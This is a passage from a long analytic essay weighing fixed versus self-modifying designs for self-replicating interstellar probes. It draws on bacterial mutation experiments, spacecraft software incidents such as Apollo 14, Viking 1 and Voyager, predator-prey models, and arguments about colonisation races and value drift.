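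A shared mistake can end the lineage even if it isn't immediately fatal. If each probe makes two copies and the mistake lowers each copy's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.45, the population shrinks by 10% per generation, and a million probes fall to one after about 131 generations. In an adaptable lineage, a single probe that found a remedy and passed it on could reverse the decline.

Whether to accept this risk depends on how it compares with the risk of drift. If the makers count only faithful probes, and an adaptable lineage would avoid shared mistakes, the fixed design is better over 54 generations only if its chance of a fatal mistake is below 42% at the higher drift rate, or below about 5% at the lower one. Adaptable probes could also all drift in the same way, for instance if every probe drew the same wrong conclusion from similar evidence. The makers could hedge by launching three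 fixed designs that used different materials and methods. If each had an independent 10% chance of a fatal mistake, there would be a 1 in 1,000 chance of all three failing, though designs by the same engineers would probably share some mistakes.

Failures may also be concentrated in certain regions. Suppose the fixed design fails at 5% of sites in three quarters of the galaxy, but at 50% in the remaining quarter, where metals are scarce. The average failure rate is only about 16%, well below the limit, but the growth factor in the metal-poor region is 0.8. Probes would keep entering that region from outside, and their descendants there would die out.

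### Bacteria that mutate more or less

Biologists can measure a similar trade-off in bacteria, because some strains, called mutators, copy their DNA less accurately than others. Mutators produce more harmful mutations but also more of the rare useful ones.

Giraud and colleagues (2001), in *Costs and benefits of high mutation rates*, followed the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* as it colonised mice. Mutators, which are strains with high mutation rates, did better at first because they adapted faster. *Benefits of mutation* (Weitzman, 2001) places this advantage within the first two weeks. It disappeared once the bacteria had adapted. Meanwhile, the mutators had collected mutations that had no effect in the mouse gut but were often harmful elsewhere, and they competed less well when they moved to new mice. Moving to a new host resembles a probe's journey to the next star, and the experiment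 suggests that a lineage could do well at one site while losing abilities it would need at another.

Later work in mice found that high mutation rates did less harm. *Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria* (Ramiro, Durão and colleagues, 2020) tracked *E. coli* in four mice for 190 days, or about 3,600 generations. In one mouse, mutator strains, with mutation rates up to 1,000 times the normal level, appeared and lived alongside ordinary strains for more than 1,000 generations. The sequenced mutators had 164 to 658 mutations each, against four or five in the ordinary bacteria, but most of the harmful mutations seemed to have very slight effects. The mutation that probably caused the high rate was harmful by itself and stopped the bacteria from growing on glucose alone. A second mutation restored their growth without lowering the mutation rate.

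The mutation rate also matters. Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018), in *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, grew eight populations of each of four strains in the laboratory for 3,000 generations and measured fitness by how fast the bacteria grew.

| Starting mutation rate, relative to the normal strain | Gain in fitness | Final mutation rate, as a share of the starting rate |
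|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 206% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 49% |
| 22 | 1.1 | 87% |
| 139 | 0.6 | 18% |

Moderate increases in mutation rate helped, but the largest did not. The strain with a 22-fold mutation rate began with much lower fitness than the others, so it may have had more room to improve. Some populations with the highest rate gained fitness and then lost it. Two of them failed to grow in any of 96 unfamiliar chemical environments, but their ancestor had failed in all 96 too, so the failure did not arise during the experiment.

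Researchers have tried to make bacteria evolve less, for much the same reason that probe makers might want a fixed design. Engineers put genes into bacteria to manufacture useful proteins, and if a protein slows the cell's growth, any mutant that stops making it will take over the culture. *Reduced evolvability of Escherichia coli MDS42* (Umenhoffer, Fehér and colleagues, 2010) describes a strain without the mobile pieces of DNA that often disable such genes by jumping into them. *Low-mutation-rate, reduced-genome Escherichia coli* (Csörgő, Fehér and colleagues, 2012) describes a version that also lacks three enzymes that make many errors when copying DNA. Removing them nearly halved the mutation rate without slowing growth. It also kept the rate steady under stress, which could raise it more than fivefold in the parent strain.

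Csörgő and colleagues then gave three strains a gene for a mildly toxic protein. After 36 hours, mutations had disabled 51.7% of the gene copies in a common industrial strain, 25.8% in the parent of the new strain, and 8.2% in the new strain itself. Cultures of the new strain also took longer to overcome the gene's effect on their growth, averaging 728 minutes compared with 572 for the parent strain. The delay is good for an engineer who wants the protein, but it means the bacteria are slower to adapt. A probe's makers face the same conflict if an instruction they value, such as sparing living worlds, slows reproduction.

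Experiments with self-copying programs in Avida can show what happens when a lineage keeps useful information about its past, which experiments with bacteria can't. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) evolved programs in a world that switched between two sets of rewards about every 30 generations. They then made every possible change of one or two instructions to the most common program in each population. A typical program from the switching world had about 46,000 variants perfectly suited to the other set of rewards, compared with at most a handful for a program from a constant world and about 16 for one from a world that switched at random among 64 states.

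Kumawat and colleagues found that these nearby variants helped programs readapt quickly to conditions their ancestors had met, while higher mutation rates helped in entirely new conditions. Stored responses could help a fixed lineage as the nearby variants helped the programs, but the makers would have to write them all before launch, so the responses would help little against a hazard nobody had foreseen.

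### Why mutation is a poor model of redesign

The populations in these experiments adapted through random changes, most of which are useless or harmful. A probe that could redesign itself would instead look for a change that solved a particular problem. Hein and Baxter describe a proposed program, the design Gödel machine, that would survey the available materials, generate designs to meet a set of requirements, and test them by simulation or with small prototypes before building anything large. Deliberate redesign could be far quicker, because a failed prototype wastes only some metal and time, whereas a harmful mutation can kill a whole organism. In the experiment by Sprouffske and colleagues, the two strains with the lowest mutation rates gained almost no fitness in their first 1,000 generations, which would take a million years at REPRO's pace.

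A designer can also choose which parts of the plan may change. A high mutation rate usually affects an organism's whole genome, but it can be confined to one place. Barnett and Rainey (2025) made bacteria switch repeatedly between two ways of living, and some lineages evolved a short stretch of DNA that mutated easily. According to the Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight*, this stretch mutated at up to 10,000 times the original rate, and the changes were reversible, so the bacteria could switch quickly between the two states. Probe designers could likewise let the design of the mining equipment vary and keep the goals read-only.

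But the comparison with bacteria understates the risks of redesign. Mutations in different cells are largely independent, so one mistake rarely affects the whole population. A probe that adopts a bad design may build it into all its offspring, and other probes that reason the same way may adopt it too. The general form of the Gödel machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the formula that scores outcomes, once it has proved that the change will increase its expected reward. If the proof relies on wrong assumptions about an unfamiliar star system, the change may not have that effect.

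The makers could allow redesign but fix the standard for judging it. Ellery and Eiben mention unpublished work from 2010 in which Setterfield and Ellery used simulated evolution to design the chassis of a planetary rover. The program varied the number and size of the wheels, the rover's weight and other features, and scored each version by its pulling force in a mathematical model of soil. A probe could run the same kind of search with the scoring formula in read-only memory. The probe would still have a fixed design if it used the results only for its own rovers and discarded them before its offspring left. But if the soil on some moon behaved differently from the model, the search would keep selecting wheels that scored well but sank in the real soil, and the probe could not correct the formula.

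## What spacecraft with fixed and changeable programs have shown

No spacecraft has built a copy of itself, but engineers have flown some computers whose programs nobody could change after launch and others that they could reprogram by radio. Several of these spacecraft developed unexpected faults. People on Earth devised the repairs, so the record is better evidence of what each kind of memory makes possible than of what a probe could do alone.

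### Apollo's woven program

The Apollo Guidance Computer, which steered the Moon missions, stored about 36,000 words of program in core rope, the wired memory that Ellery suggests for probes. It also had 2,000 words of erasable memory for values that changed during the flight. A design guide from the NASA Office of Logic Design gives the reasons for choosing fixed memory. It is compact, the program survives a power failure or a programming error, and engineers know that the program in flight is exactly the one they tested. But they must finish the program well before launch. Each change to Apollo's program required new rope modules, which took about four weeks to make. Checking a new program took at least as long, and the wait for rope had not delayed a launch by the time the guide was written.

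Apollo's designers also found it hard to judge how much program they would need. Their first design, in 1961, allowed for 4,000 words, and by 1964 they had raised this to 36,000. The makers of a probe with read-only instructions could also revise their plan until launch, but anything they hadn't thought of by then would be missing from every copy.

Apollo 14 ran into such an omission in 1971. About three hours before the descent to the Moon, as the programmer Don Eyles recalls in Hack the Moon's *In Their Own Words*, ground control noticed a signal that the lander's abort button had been pressed, though nobody had pressed it. According to IEEE Spectrum, a loose ball of solder floating inside the switch was shorting it. If the switch shorted during the descent, the computer would abandon the landing.

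Nobody could rewrite the program in rope memory, but it read values from erasable memory. *Masking the Abort Discrete* (Fjeld, 2009) explains how programmers at MIT used this. Four times a second, a monitoring routine checked a flag that showed whether aborts were allowed. It also checked the mode register, which held the number of the running program. The routine ignored the abort button if the flag was off or the register showed that an abort was already under way.

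Clearing the flag before the descent would not have been enough, because the ignition routine set it again 0.2 seconds after the engine started. The programmers therefore gave the astronauts, Alan Shepard and Edgar Mitchell, a longer procedure:

1. Before ignition, Mitchell enters the number of an abort program in the mode register. The monitoring routine now ignores the button.
2. The engine starts. The computer would normally open the throttle after 26 seconds, but it won't do so with the wrong number in the register, so Shepard opens it by hand.
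3. Mitchell sets a second flag, which lets the guidance program begin steering.
4. He clears the abort flag, so that the routine will ignore the button whatever the register contains.
5. He restores the landing program's number. Without it, the computer would rely too heavily on the landing radar at high altitude. Shepard then moves his throttle control to minimum, and the computer takes over the engine.

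The programmers had less than four hours to devise the workaround and have it tested on the ground. Shepard was two seconds late with the throttle, but the landing went ahead. With the workaround in place, Mitchell would have had to type another sequence in a real emergency before the abort button worked.

The landing depended on a fixed program that acted partly on values in erasable memory, and on people who knew the program well enough to predict what a false value would do. The episode also shows a risk in relying on read-only memory for safety, because a few false entries in erasable memory disabled the abort monitor, a safety function that nobody could alter. A probe's read-only rule against mining living worlds would have the same weakness if it applied only while a changeable flag marked the survey as unfinished.

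### Phobos 1 and the leftover test

The Soviet Mars probe Phobos 1 failed because its software allowed an operation in flight that was meant only for ground tests. On 29 August 1988, controllers sent it an update with one wrong character. According to The Space Review, the flight software lacked the safeguards to stop the error, and the probe switched off its attitude control, the system that kept it facing the right way. By the usual account, the builders had left the test routine in the probe's permanent memory, and the faulty command set it running.

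Phobos 1 gradually turned away from the Sun, so its solar panels stopped charging its batteries, which ran down. Its antenna also no longer pointed at Earth, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Solar Study Plan Hindered as Soviet Spacecraft Phobos 1 Loses Contact*. Controllers learned of the trouble only when the probe missed a communications session on 2 September.

Permanent memory preserves dangerous routines as well as useful ones. The makers of a self-replicating probe might write a routine that turns off the life detector so they can test the excavators on Earth. If they left it in the core instructions, every descendant would carry it, and one bad command or damaged variable could start it. Designers therefore need to check for what a program should not contain, as well as for what is missing, before they make it permanent.

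### Voyager's changing programs

The two Voyagers, launched in 1977, each have three computers that engineers can reprogram. Their signals weakened as they flew outwards, so the spacecraft could send fewer bits per second. Before Voyager 2 reached Uranus in 1986, engineers gave it a program to compress its images. *Voyager Image Data Compression and Block Encoding*, a conference paper, describes a method that lets people on Earth rebuild each picture exactly. Compression made errors more damaging, since one wrong bit can spoil many points of a compressed picture but only one point of an uncompressed one, so the engineers protected the data with a Reed–Solomon code. They had considered the combination too risky for the main mission to Jupiter and Saturn.

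To do the extra work, Voyager 2 ran its two data computers in parallel, although one was meant as a spare, so it had more capacity but less in reserve. *Engineering Voyager 2's encounter with Uranus* also mentions a failure in the compression instructions, which the engineers overcame. On the scale of five levels of adaptation, these changes were tuning and new procedures, because the hardware and the aim of exploring stayed the same. *The Planetary Report* still credited the reprogrammable computers with keeping the Voyagers useful.

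Some later repairs could have been made without a changeable program. In 2010 a single flipped bit scrambled the format of Voyager 2's data, and JPL (2010), the NASA laboratory that runs the mission, reported that resetting the computer fixed the problem. A majority vote among three copies of the bit would have corrected it automatically.

Voyager 1 had a more serious fault on 14 November 2023, when its data became unreadable. NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution* reports that in March 2024 engineers sent a command that prompted the data computer to transmit its memory contents. One chip had failed. According to EEJournal, the chip stored only 256 bits, but each bit belonged to a different word, so its loss ruined 256 words of memory.

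No single free space was large enough for all the lost code, so the engineers divided it into sections, adjusted them so that they still worked together, and corrected every reference to their old locations. They sent the first section on 18 April, and NASA reported that two days later they had readable engineering data for the first time in five months. The science data were back by June.

This repair needed spare rewritable memory and people who understood the code. A fixed design could have survived the same fault without either, because the dead chip affected only one bit in each word and a Hamming code would have kept the program readable. Redundancy can replace a repair team for faults that designers can foresee, such as chip failures.

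The Voyagers' aging has been harder to plan for. Each spacecraft loses about four watts of power a year as its plutonium decays. If power runs short, an automatic safeguard shuts down whatever the craft can do without. By October 2024 the engineers had already turned off all of that except the science instruments, so when they switched on a heater, the safeguard turned off Voyager 1's main transmitter instead. The weaker transmitter that replaced it could not deliver data from that distance. The safeguard had worked as designed, but the spacecraft had nothing left to spare. SciTechDaily's *Inside Voyager 1's Comeback* (2024) also reports that the engineers had turned off some instruments' heaters, and the instruments kept working at lower temperatures than anyone had tested. A fixed program that treated the tested temperature as a limit would have kept the heaters on and turned off something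 else.

Engineers turned off a particle instrument on Voyager 2 in March 2025 and its counterpart on Voyager 1 in April 2026. Clarksville Online's *NASA Powers Down Voyager 1 Instrument to Extend Life of Interstellar Spacecraft* (2026) says the teams had agreed on the order of shutdowns years before. A read-only program could have contained such a list. JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) describes a later change. In September 2026, engineers simultaneously switched from three devices that helped keep Voyager 1 warm to three others that used less power. Without this change, they might have had to turn off another instrument by summer 2027. A read-only program probably would not have included it.

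Voyager 1 stopped sending data again on 14 November 2026. *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* (IBTimes UK) explains that the craft still transmits a plain radio signal, which shows that its antenna points at Earth, and that NASA suspects the data computer. Four days after the fault appeared, the craft was one light-day from Earth, so each question and answer now takes two days. *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that NASA was still looking for the cause on 27 November. A diagnosis that requires ten exchanges would take 20 days at this distance and more than 80 years at Alpha Centauri.

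Reprogramming can work around a worn part for a while but can't replace it, however much time is available. According to *Light-day journey* (Foust, 2026), the head of NASA's heliophysics division worries less about Voyager's power than about a diaphragm that is breaking up in a fuel tank and could disable the thrusters. A self-replicating probe might be better off than Voyager, since a factory that can build a whole probe should be able to make a new diaphragm.

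### The update that silenced Viking 1

Viking 1's lander had been on Mars for more than six years when controllers sent it a new routine for its batteries in November 1982. According to AMSAT, an amateur satellite organisation, the lander stored the routine in temporary memory, where an error check found nothing wrong. Controllers then ordered it to move the routine into working memory, and contact ended at once. Their chart of the memory was out of date, and they had overwritten the instructions that kept the antenna pointed at Earth. After several months of sending commands, JPL concluded that it could not restore contact.

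The error check had worked, because the routine arrived exactly as the controllers wrote it. But they had chosen the wrong place to put it, which no check on the text could reveal. Voyager's engineers avoided this danger in 2024 by reading out the computer's actual memory before they moved anything. A probe that rewrote its own program could also read its memory directly and would not need a chart, but it could still overwrite something whose purpose it did not understand.

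Viking 1 might have survived if its antenna instructions had been in read-only memory, but Voyager 2 would have sent far fewer pictures from Uranus if its image program could not have been changed. These cases are too few to show which kind of memory is safer overall. They are also not typical, since writers retell the stories of Viking and Phobos because one small slip destroyed each craft, while updates that work rarely attract attention. NASA's *Significant Incidents In Uncrewed Missions* includes many losses unrelated to updates, such as those caused by failed gyroscopes, reaction wheels and power converters.

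Apollo's rope memory had to work for flights of about two weeks at most, whereas the Voyagers have flown for 49 years. NASA says that engineers send Voyager 1 commands every week. At that rate, they would have sent about 2,500 sets of commands in 49 years, none of which has ended the mission. That record would still be consistent with a risk of about 1 in 800 that any one set is fatal. If a factory changed its program every week for 5,000 years, it would make 260,000 changes, and at that risk more than 300 would be fatal on average.

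None of these craft made copies of themselves, so none could pass on a mistake. Among self-replicating probes, an error like Viking's would probably be less dangerous than a milder one that left the probe able to reproduce.

### A small program that nobody rewrites

Spacecraft designers often combine fixed and changeable memory by protecting a small program that can restore a larger one. The Gemini capsules of the 1960s used an early form of this, in which only equipment on the ground could change one third of each word in memory, making that third effectively read-only in flight. The last five capsules also carried a magnetic tape with room for 85,000 short words, from which the computer could reload its memory if something altered it. Gemini 4's memory had been altered in flight, before the tape was available.

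In a typical modern arrangement, the protected part is a boot program, the first program to run whenever the computer starts. Recovery works roughly like this:

1. The main program must restart a hardware timer at regular intervals. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and restarts the computer.
2. The boot program starts from memory that the main program cannot change.
3. It computes a check value for each stored copy of the main program and loads the first copy that passes.
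4. If no copy passes, or the craft keeps restarting, it enters safe mode. It turns its solar panels towards the Sun and its antenna towards Earth, stops all other work and waits for commands.

Safe mode doesn't need a restart. JPL describes Voyager's version, called fault protection, as an automatic response that puts the craft in a stable state and pauses normal operations until engineers can act. In October 2026, Voyager 1 was silent during two scheduled sessions, then resumed contact before anyone had sent it a command. Engineers found that one group of thrusters had gone offline and the backups had turned on, but had not yet explained the silence.

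A protected routine for finding the Sun and Earth might have saved Phobos 1 and Viking 1, which were each left unable to receive a correction by the error that needed correcting. But such a routine is only as reliable as the data it uses. When NASA lost Mars Global Surveyor in 2006, the craft's emergency mode followed its rules and made the damage worse. According to Scientific American, an update went to the wrong place in memory and altered the instructions for the solar panels. Months later, a command tried to turn one panel too far. The software registered a jammed panel and switched to emergency mode, which left a battery facing the Sun. The battery overheated, the software treated the heat as a sign of a full charge, and charging stopped. The craft would have run out of power within about 12 hours.

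A self-replicating probe could use the same arrangement, with its core instructions as the protected program and its learned methods as the changeable one. It could try a new way of smelting nickel and return to the original if the furnace failed. But it could not rely on waiting in safe mode for a command, which might take tens of thousands of years to reach the far side of the galaxy. Its boot program would need a complete working version to fall back on, including everything required to mine, build and navigate, so the protected part would no longer be small.

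Protection against value drift would also require different triggers. A probe that had learned to mine living worlds would still restart its timer on time, and its learned program would pass the check if the probe had computed the check value itself. A timer might not have caught Viking 1's fault either because, as AMSAT points out, the new battery routine may have kept working after the antenna stopped pointing at Earth.

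## Competition with mutants and with rival designs

Besides pursuing the wrong goals, a mutant probe that still works could take apart probes that follow the original instructions and use their metal and machinery to copy itself. Chyba and Hand suggested in 2005 that such predators might explain why nobody has seen any probes. They would be a serious problem for a lineage with read-only instructions, because its probes cannot evolve better defences or pass on what they learn about an attacker.

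### Predators that live on other probes

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, studied this idea with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. For each star, let R be the number of prey and P the number of predators, both in thousands, and measure time in millions of years. Without travel between stars, and with the values he used most, the equations are

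dR/dt = 0.6R(1 − R/20) − 1.333RP

dP/dt = PR − P

The prey multiply until they approach 20,000, the most that the star's resources can support. The predators multiply by consuming prey and die off if there are too few prey.

Forgan started with 1,800 prey and 1,000 predators at one of 500 stars, and linked the stars by the shortest network that connected them all. A fixed fraction of each population set off along every link, with fewer probes taking the longer ones. The numbers of predators and prey rose and fell in cycles of about nine million years before becoming steady. When he cut the rate of travel to a millionth, the populations took 200 to 400 million years to become steady, but the final totals were much the same. When growth rates or resources varied between stars, the numbers kept fluctuating, but many prey still survived. Forgan concluded that predators cannot explain why we see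 no sign of alien probes.

His result is less comforting for the makers of a fixed lineage. In the steady state, the equations give about 1,000 prey and 430 predators per star, so the predators keep the prey 95% below the 20,000 probes that each star could otherwise support. If the prey doubled their growth rate, the number of predators would double and the number of prey would stay at 1,000. The prey could become more numerous only by being harder to catch or less useful as material.

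In Forgan's model, predators do not search for prey, and prey never hide, flee or fight back. The number of attacks at each star is proportional to R times P, as if the probes met at random, and predators leave for other stars at the same rate whether or not there is prey to find.

### Predators that can also mine

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, changed an important assumption. Foxes starve without rabbits, but a mutant probe can presumably still mine asteroids. With x original probes and y predators, their equations are

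dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy + (A − γ)y + Bx

The originals grow at rate α = 1, lose probes to predators at a rate set by β = 0.5, and turn into predators by mutation at rate B = 0.01. The predators gain from their prey (δ = 0.1) and from mining (A = 0.95), and die at rate γ = 0.2. Chen and colleagues chose these values for illustration and did not specify units.

Starting from 300 of each, the originals soon die out and the predators grow exponentially. The originals decline whenever y is above (α − B)/β, or 1.98, and the predators keep growing at a rate of 0.75 even when there are no originals left. The prey therefore can't recover as they do in Forgan's model, where predators starve when prey are scarce. The originals die out even if B is zero and the mutation happened only once. A low mutation rate therefore doesn't protect a lineage after the first successful predator appears,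 so the error-correcting codes and checks have to prevent that first one. Both models begin with predators present, and neither estimates how likely they are to arise.

Chen and colleagues left distance out of their model, so any predator can meet any original probe at any time. This is close to a worst case for the prey.

Chen and colleagues advise against adding a kill code that stops a probe from gathering material once it has mutated too far to recognise the originals as its own kind. Such a code links recognition to foraging, so a single mutation could damage both. The result might be a predator that can't mine and lives only on the originals, and the total number of probes would then cycle or level off. Chen and colleagues would rather keep the two systems separate, so that any predators can also mine, replace the originals and continue to spread.

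This advice suits makers who want as many probes as possible, of any kind, but the opposite advice applies to makers who want faithful probes. In one of the paper's examples, where the predators can't mine and have a death rate of 5,000, the model settles at about 47,600 originals and two predators. If the predators can mine, no originals are left. The warning about linked systems is still useful, though. Makers could trigger the kill code when a check of the core instructions fails, and keep that code separate from the circuits that recognise other probes.

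### Catching a moving frontier

Interstellar distances would make it hard for predator probes to catch their prey. Wiley points out that animals get caught partly because they rest, eat and don't always run at full speed. Probes at an expanding frontier travel outwards as fast as they can, and a predator could hardly chase one down between stars at a tenth of the speed of light. It could attack while the prey stopped to build copies, but it would have to stop and build too. If the two are equally fast, predators that arise on one side of the home star can never catch the frontier on the opposite side before it reaches the edge of the galaxy. They can only keep the lineage out of the region beyond them, which Wiley calls a predator shadow. To enclose the lineage, predators would have to arise separately on every side, and he thinks reliable copying makes that unlikely.

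The argument assumes that predators and prey spread at equal speed, which may be wrong. Forgan expects that cannibalising another probe would be the most energy-efficient way to build a copy, and it might also be the quickest. In Tipler's example, a probe takes 100 years to fly five light years and another 100 to build a copy. If ready-made parts let a predator build in 50 years, predators would advance a third faster than their prey. If a predator arose at the frontier 1,000 light years from home, its descendants would reach the opposite side of the frontier after 240,000 years, when that side was 7,000 light years from home. Wiley considers predators that stop less often, but expects them to overtake the prey in only one direction. That is true at first, but predators that stay faster eventually overtake the frontier everywhere, unless the prey fill the galaxy first.

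Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, accept the argument about the frontier but note that probes waiting in explored systems remain exposed. This matters for any mission that begins after arrival, such as guarding living worlds. They also reject Wiley's comparison of probe replications with cell divisions in a human body, because each probe would have many cell-like components and complex software. The comparison therefore understates the number of places where a fault could arise. They agree, however, that the danger would not stop every civilisation from building probes.

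Probes could also face predators that did not arise by mutation. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) describes Sagan and Newman's suggestion that some civilisations might build machines to hunt self-replicating probes. Error-correcting codes would not protect a lineage from these hunters, because the codes only correct the lineage's own copying errors. Ellery cites an estimate that unrestrained probes would number about 10⁴⁷ after 150 generations and then cannibalise each other, presumably because they would have run out of other material.

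### Selection at the frontier

A rival could also defeat a fixed lineage without attacking it, by reaching the empty stars first. Hanson (1998) analyses such a race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. He assumes that colonists' goals vary or can change, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so the first to arrive gets it. If the race continues for long enough, the colonists at the leading edge will be those who can sustain the highest average speed.

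Hanson expresses the limit on speed in terms of growth per generation:

G = R / (C × A)

The number of surviving offspring a colony has is G = R/(CA), where R is the resources it has built up when it launches its probes, C is the resources each probe takes, and A is the number that must set out for one to arrive. At the leading edge, G falls to 1. Colonists there could have more surviving offspring by launching later or flying more cautiously, but others who accepted just one would pull ahead. A colony might launch a million probes and lose all but one. Colonists would also put far more resources into each probe to make it tougher, because fewer would then have to leave. If a trillion ordinary probes must leave for one to arrive, only a million are needed if they are twice as penetrating, and only a thousand if they are twice as penetrating again.

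In a race to colonise space, anything that doesn't add to speed is a handicap. Hanson compares the outcome to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind and keep their ancestors' preferences hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations. A later essay, *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, applies similar reasoning to whole civilisations and predicts that the most expansive ones will hold values that favour expansion.

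If a lineage of probes can change its values and spends resources on its goals, its faster and less scrupulous members will take over the frontier. In a fixed lineage, all the probes have the same instructions, so selection has no differences to act on. The lineage keeps its goals but may lose the frontier to a rival.

Hanson's model also favours a fixed design in one respect, because it assumes that technology does not change. Hanson argues that engineers will eventually have explored most of what physical laws allow. The colonists in the model differ in when they launch, how far they fly and how much risk they accept. With technology fixed, makers could work out the fastest strategy in advance and write it into read-only memory, including how a probe should respond if it falls behind.

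### Shulman's reply

In 2012 Shulman argued that having goals other than expansion puts a civilisation at almost no disadvantage in such a race. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations, one that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and one that only wants to spread. If the first civilisation follows his plan and spreads before producing welfare, its probes carry nothing extra during the race except the instructions for later. Data would be a small part of a probe's mass, so increasing the data by a billionth might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion. Its probes would fall 0.01 light years behind while the pure expanders travelled 10 billion light years. Chance differences, such as the spacing of stars and collisions with meteorites, would matter far more.

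The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away, so probes can reach only those within a few billion light years. A slightly slower probe with a head start may therefore never be overtaken, as it would be in unlimited space. A probe slower by one part in a trillion would keep a lead of 10 light years for 10 trillion light years, about a thousand times the distance in Shulman's example.

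An early reader of the argument agreed that patient civilisations could compete in this way, but noted that it takes great foresight and self-control. A fixed design has an advantage here because read-only instructions can preserve a plan to wait over any number of generations, even when using the resources at once would be tempting.

The plan works less well for goals that limit how a probe may spread. A probe ordered to produce welfare can wait until the race is over, but one ordered to spare living worlds must follow that order at every stop. If looking for life adds a year at each of the 20,000 stops on the way across the galaxy, the probes will arrive 20,000 years later than rivals that don't look.

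### The price of being unable to improve

Shulman calculated the resources needed to store goals. A fixed design also prevents its lineage from adopting a better engine or a faster way to build. Suppose the fixed lineage's frontier would cross the galaxy in 4 million years, as in Tipler's example, and a rival improves early in the race and then stays faster. The table shows the head start the fixed lineage needs to reach the far side first.

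| Rival's advantage in average speed | Head start needed |
|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | About two minutes |
| 0.1% | 4,000 years |
| 1% | 40,000 years |
| 10% | 364,000 years |
| 50% | 1.3 million years |

The first row uses Shulman's figure for the disadvantage of carrying goals. The other rows show what a rival could gain by learning, and the fixed lineage would need a far longer head start to offset those gains. In Tipler's example, an advantage of 10% is quite plausible, since a rival could gain slightly more than that by building its copies in 80 years instead of 100. If the fixed lineage had left 10,000 years earlier, the rival would overtake it 2,500 light years from home.

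If the probes travel close to the limits of physics, as Shulman assumes, rivals are less likely to gain large advantages. If a fixed probe already flies at 99.9% of the speed of light, no rival can fly more than about 0.1% faster. But average speed also depends on the time spent building at each stop, which rivals might still reduce. His reply is therefore persuasive about the disadvantage of having goals, but it shows that a fixed design can compete only if little is left to learn.

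Finnveden and colleagues suggest that values would mostly stop outcompeting one another if AI systems were equally good at practical tasks whatever their final goals. They list mature technology as a separate source of stability, because new inventions would no longer unsettle a society. A fixed lineage needs mature technology for a different reason, since it can use only what was in its plan at launch.

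### One flexible defector

Remmelt Ellen objected to Shulman's probes, arguing that programs able to change and branch into different versions become better at using resources and multiplying than rigid ones. If even one group launched an adaptable design, that design could outgrow all the error-minimising probes and consume the galaxy indiscriminately, perhaps including the remaining life on Earth. Ellen also argued that someone could alter a safe design at any time to gain an advantage.

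The objection depends on two conditions that Ellen himself states or hints at. The change must bring an advantage, which he questions in passing, and the fixed probes must be unable to copy the change without weakening their obedience to the original instructions. A fixed probe might imitate a rival's better furnace during its own life, but its offspring would start without that knowledge and have to rediscover the improvement. Any improvement that takes long to learn therefore easily meets the second condition.

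Random mutation is unlikely to produce the advantage. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) considers AI models that reproduce by copying their own weights. Mutations in the weights broke the replicators. Some populations collapsed, while others switched mutation off, then copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving. The paper distinguishes these populations from a lineage that modifies itself and passes the changes on to its descendants. Ellen's argument depends on this second kind of lineage, which could keep useful changes without waiting for lucky mutations.

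A lineage that changes itself may also lose its unity. In a discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden suggested that random errors might split a future civilisation into squabbling factions that a unified enemy could easily conquer, rather than slowly corrupting its values. Even a civilisation that didn't care about value drift would then have almost as much reason to prevent errors as one that feared it.

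How much unity helps a fixed lineage depends on what it and its rivals are competing for. Divisions could be fatal in a struggle over settled stars. They matter less in a race for empty ones, where the faster factions will lead even if they quarrel, but unity can still help there. Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* describes groups of colonists who avoid sending probes to the same star and keep outsiders away from their path. Such groups waste fewer probes and could gradually gain a larger share of the frontier. Probes with identical instructions seem well suited to this kind of coordination, provided they interpret the instructions the same way.

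### Whether redundancy is a burden

Protecting the instructions also takes resources that a rival without this protection could use for growth. The scheme for keeping a petabyte intact for a billion years stores 25 copies of every bit, five at each of five sites. One reader, Trammell, asked Finnveden whether using 24/25 of a civilisation's storage for spare copies would weaken it against competitors, and noted that the answer depends on how much of its total resources go to storing information.

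Finnveden replied that protection would take a lot of resources if the civilisation had to protect every bit it ever produced or used, but not if it only had to protect a few crucial files, such as the minds of some decision-makers. Similarly, a probe's core instructions need protection, but its maps, schedules and sensor readings don't, since a probe with a fixed design will discard them anyway.

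For REPRO, whose plan is about 9 trillion bits, 25 copies would take about 28 terabytes. If Shulman's probe protected only its final directive, which takes up one gigabyte in each exabyte, the 24 extra copies would increase its storage by 24 parts in a billion. Keeping 25 copies of all its programs and technical knowledge would multiply its storage by 25. But a probe in flight can't keep copies at five separate sites, and a good error-correcting code needs much less space than repetition. Redundancy is a minor handicap with dense memory, but a serious one if the makers store the whole plan in bulky core rope.

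Trammell also suggested that even a civilisation without rivals might accept some risk of drift in exchange for ten times as much usable storage. Finnveden thought most would refuse. A civilisation with limited wants would have resources to spare for safety, while one with unlimited wants would care most about the distant resources that drift could put at risk. He allowed for exceptions, such as a civilisation that valued the near future more than the far future. Makers racing a rival have less freedom to choose safety, because any speed they give up lets the rival take stars they can't recover later.

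### Head start, maturity and defence

Makers who launch early gain a head start, but they fix a less developed plan in memory. If crossing the galaxy takes 4 million years, another year of research is worth the wait as long as it raises the average speed by more than one part in 4 million. A century of work that made the probes 1% faster would bring them to the far side nearly 40,000 years sooner. The makers should therefore wait until progress has almost stopped, unless a rival is about to launch. Hanson also expects later, richer expeditions to be able to overrun early colonists while the home system is still growing rapidly, which makes an early launch less secure.

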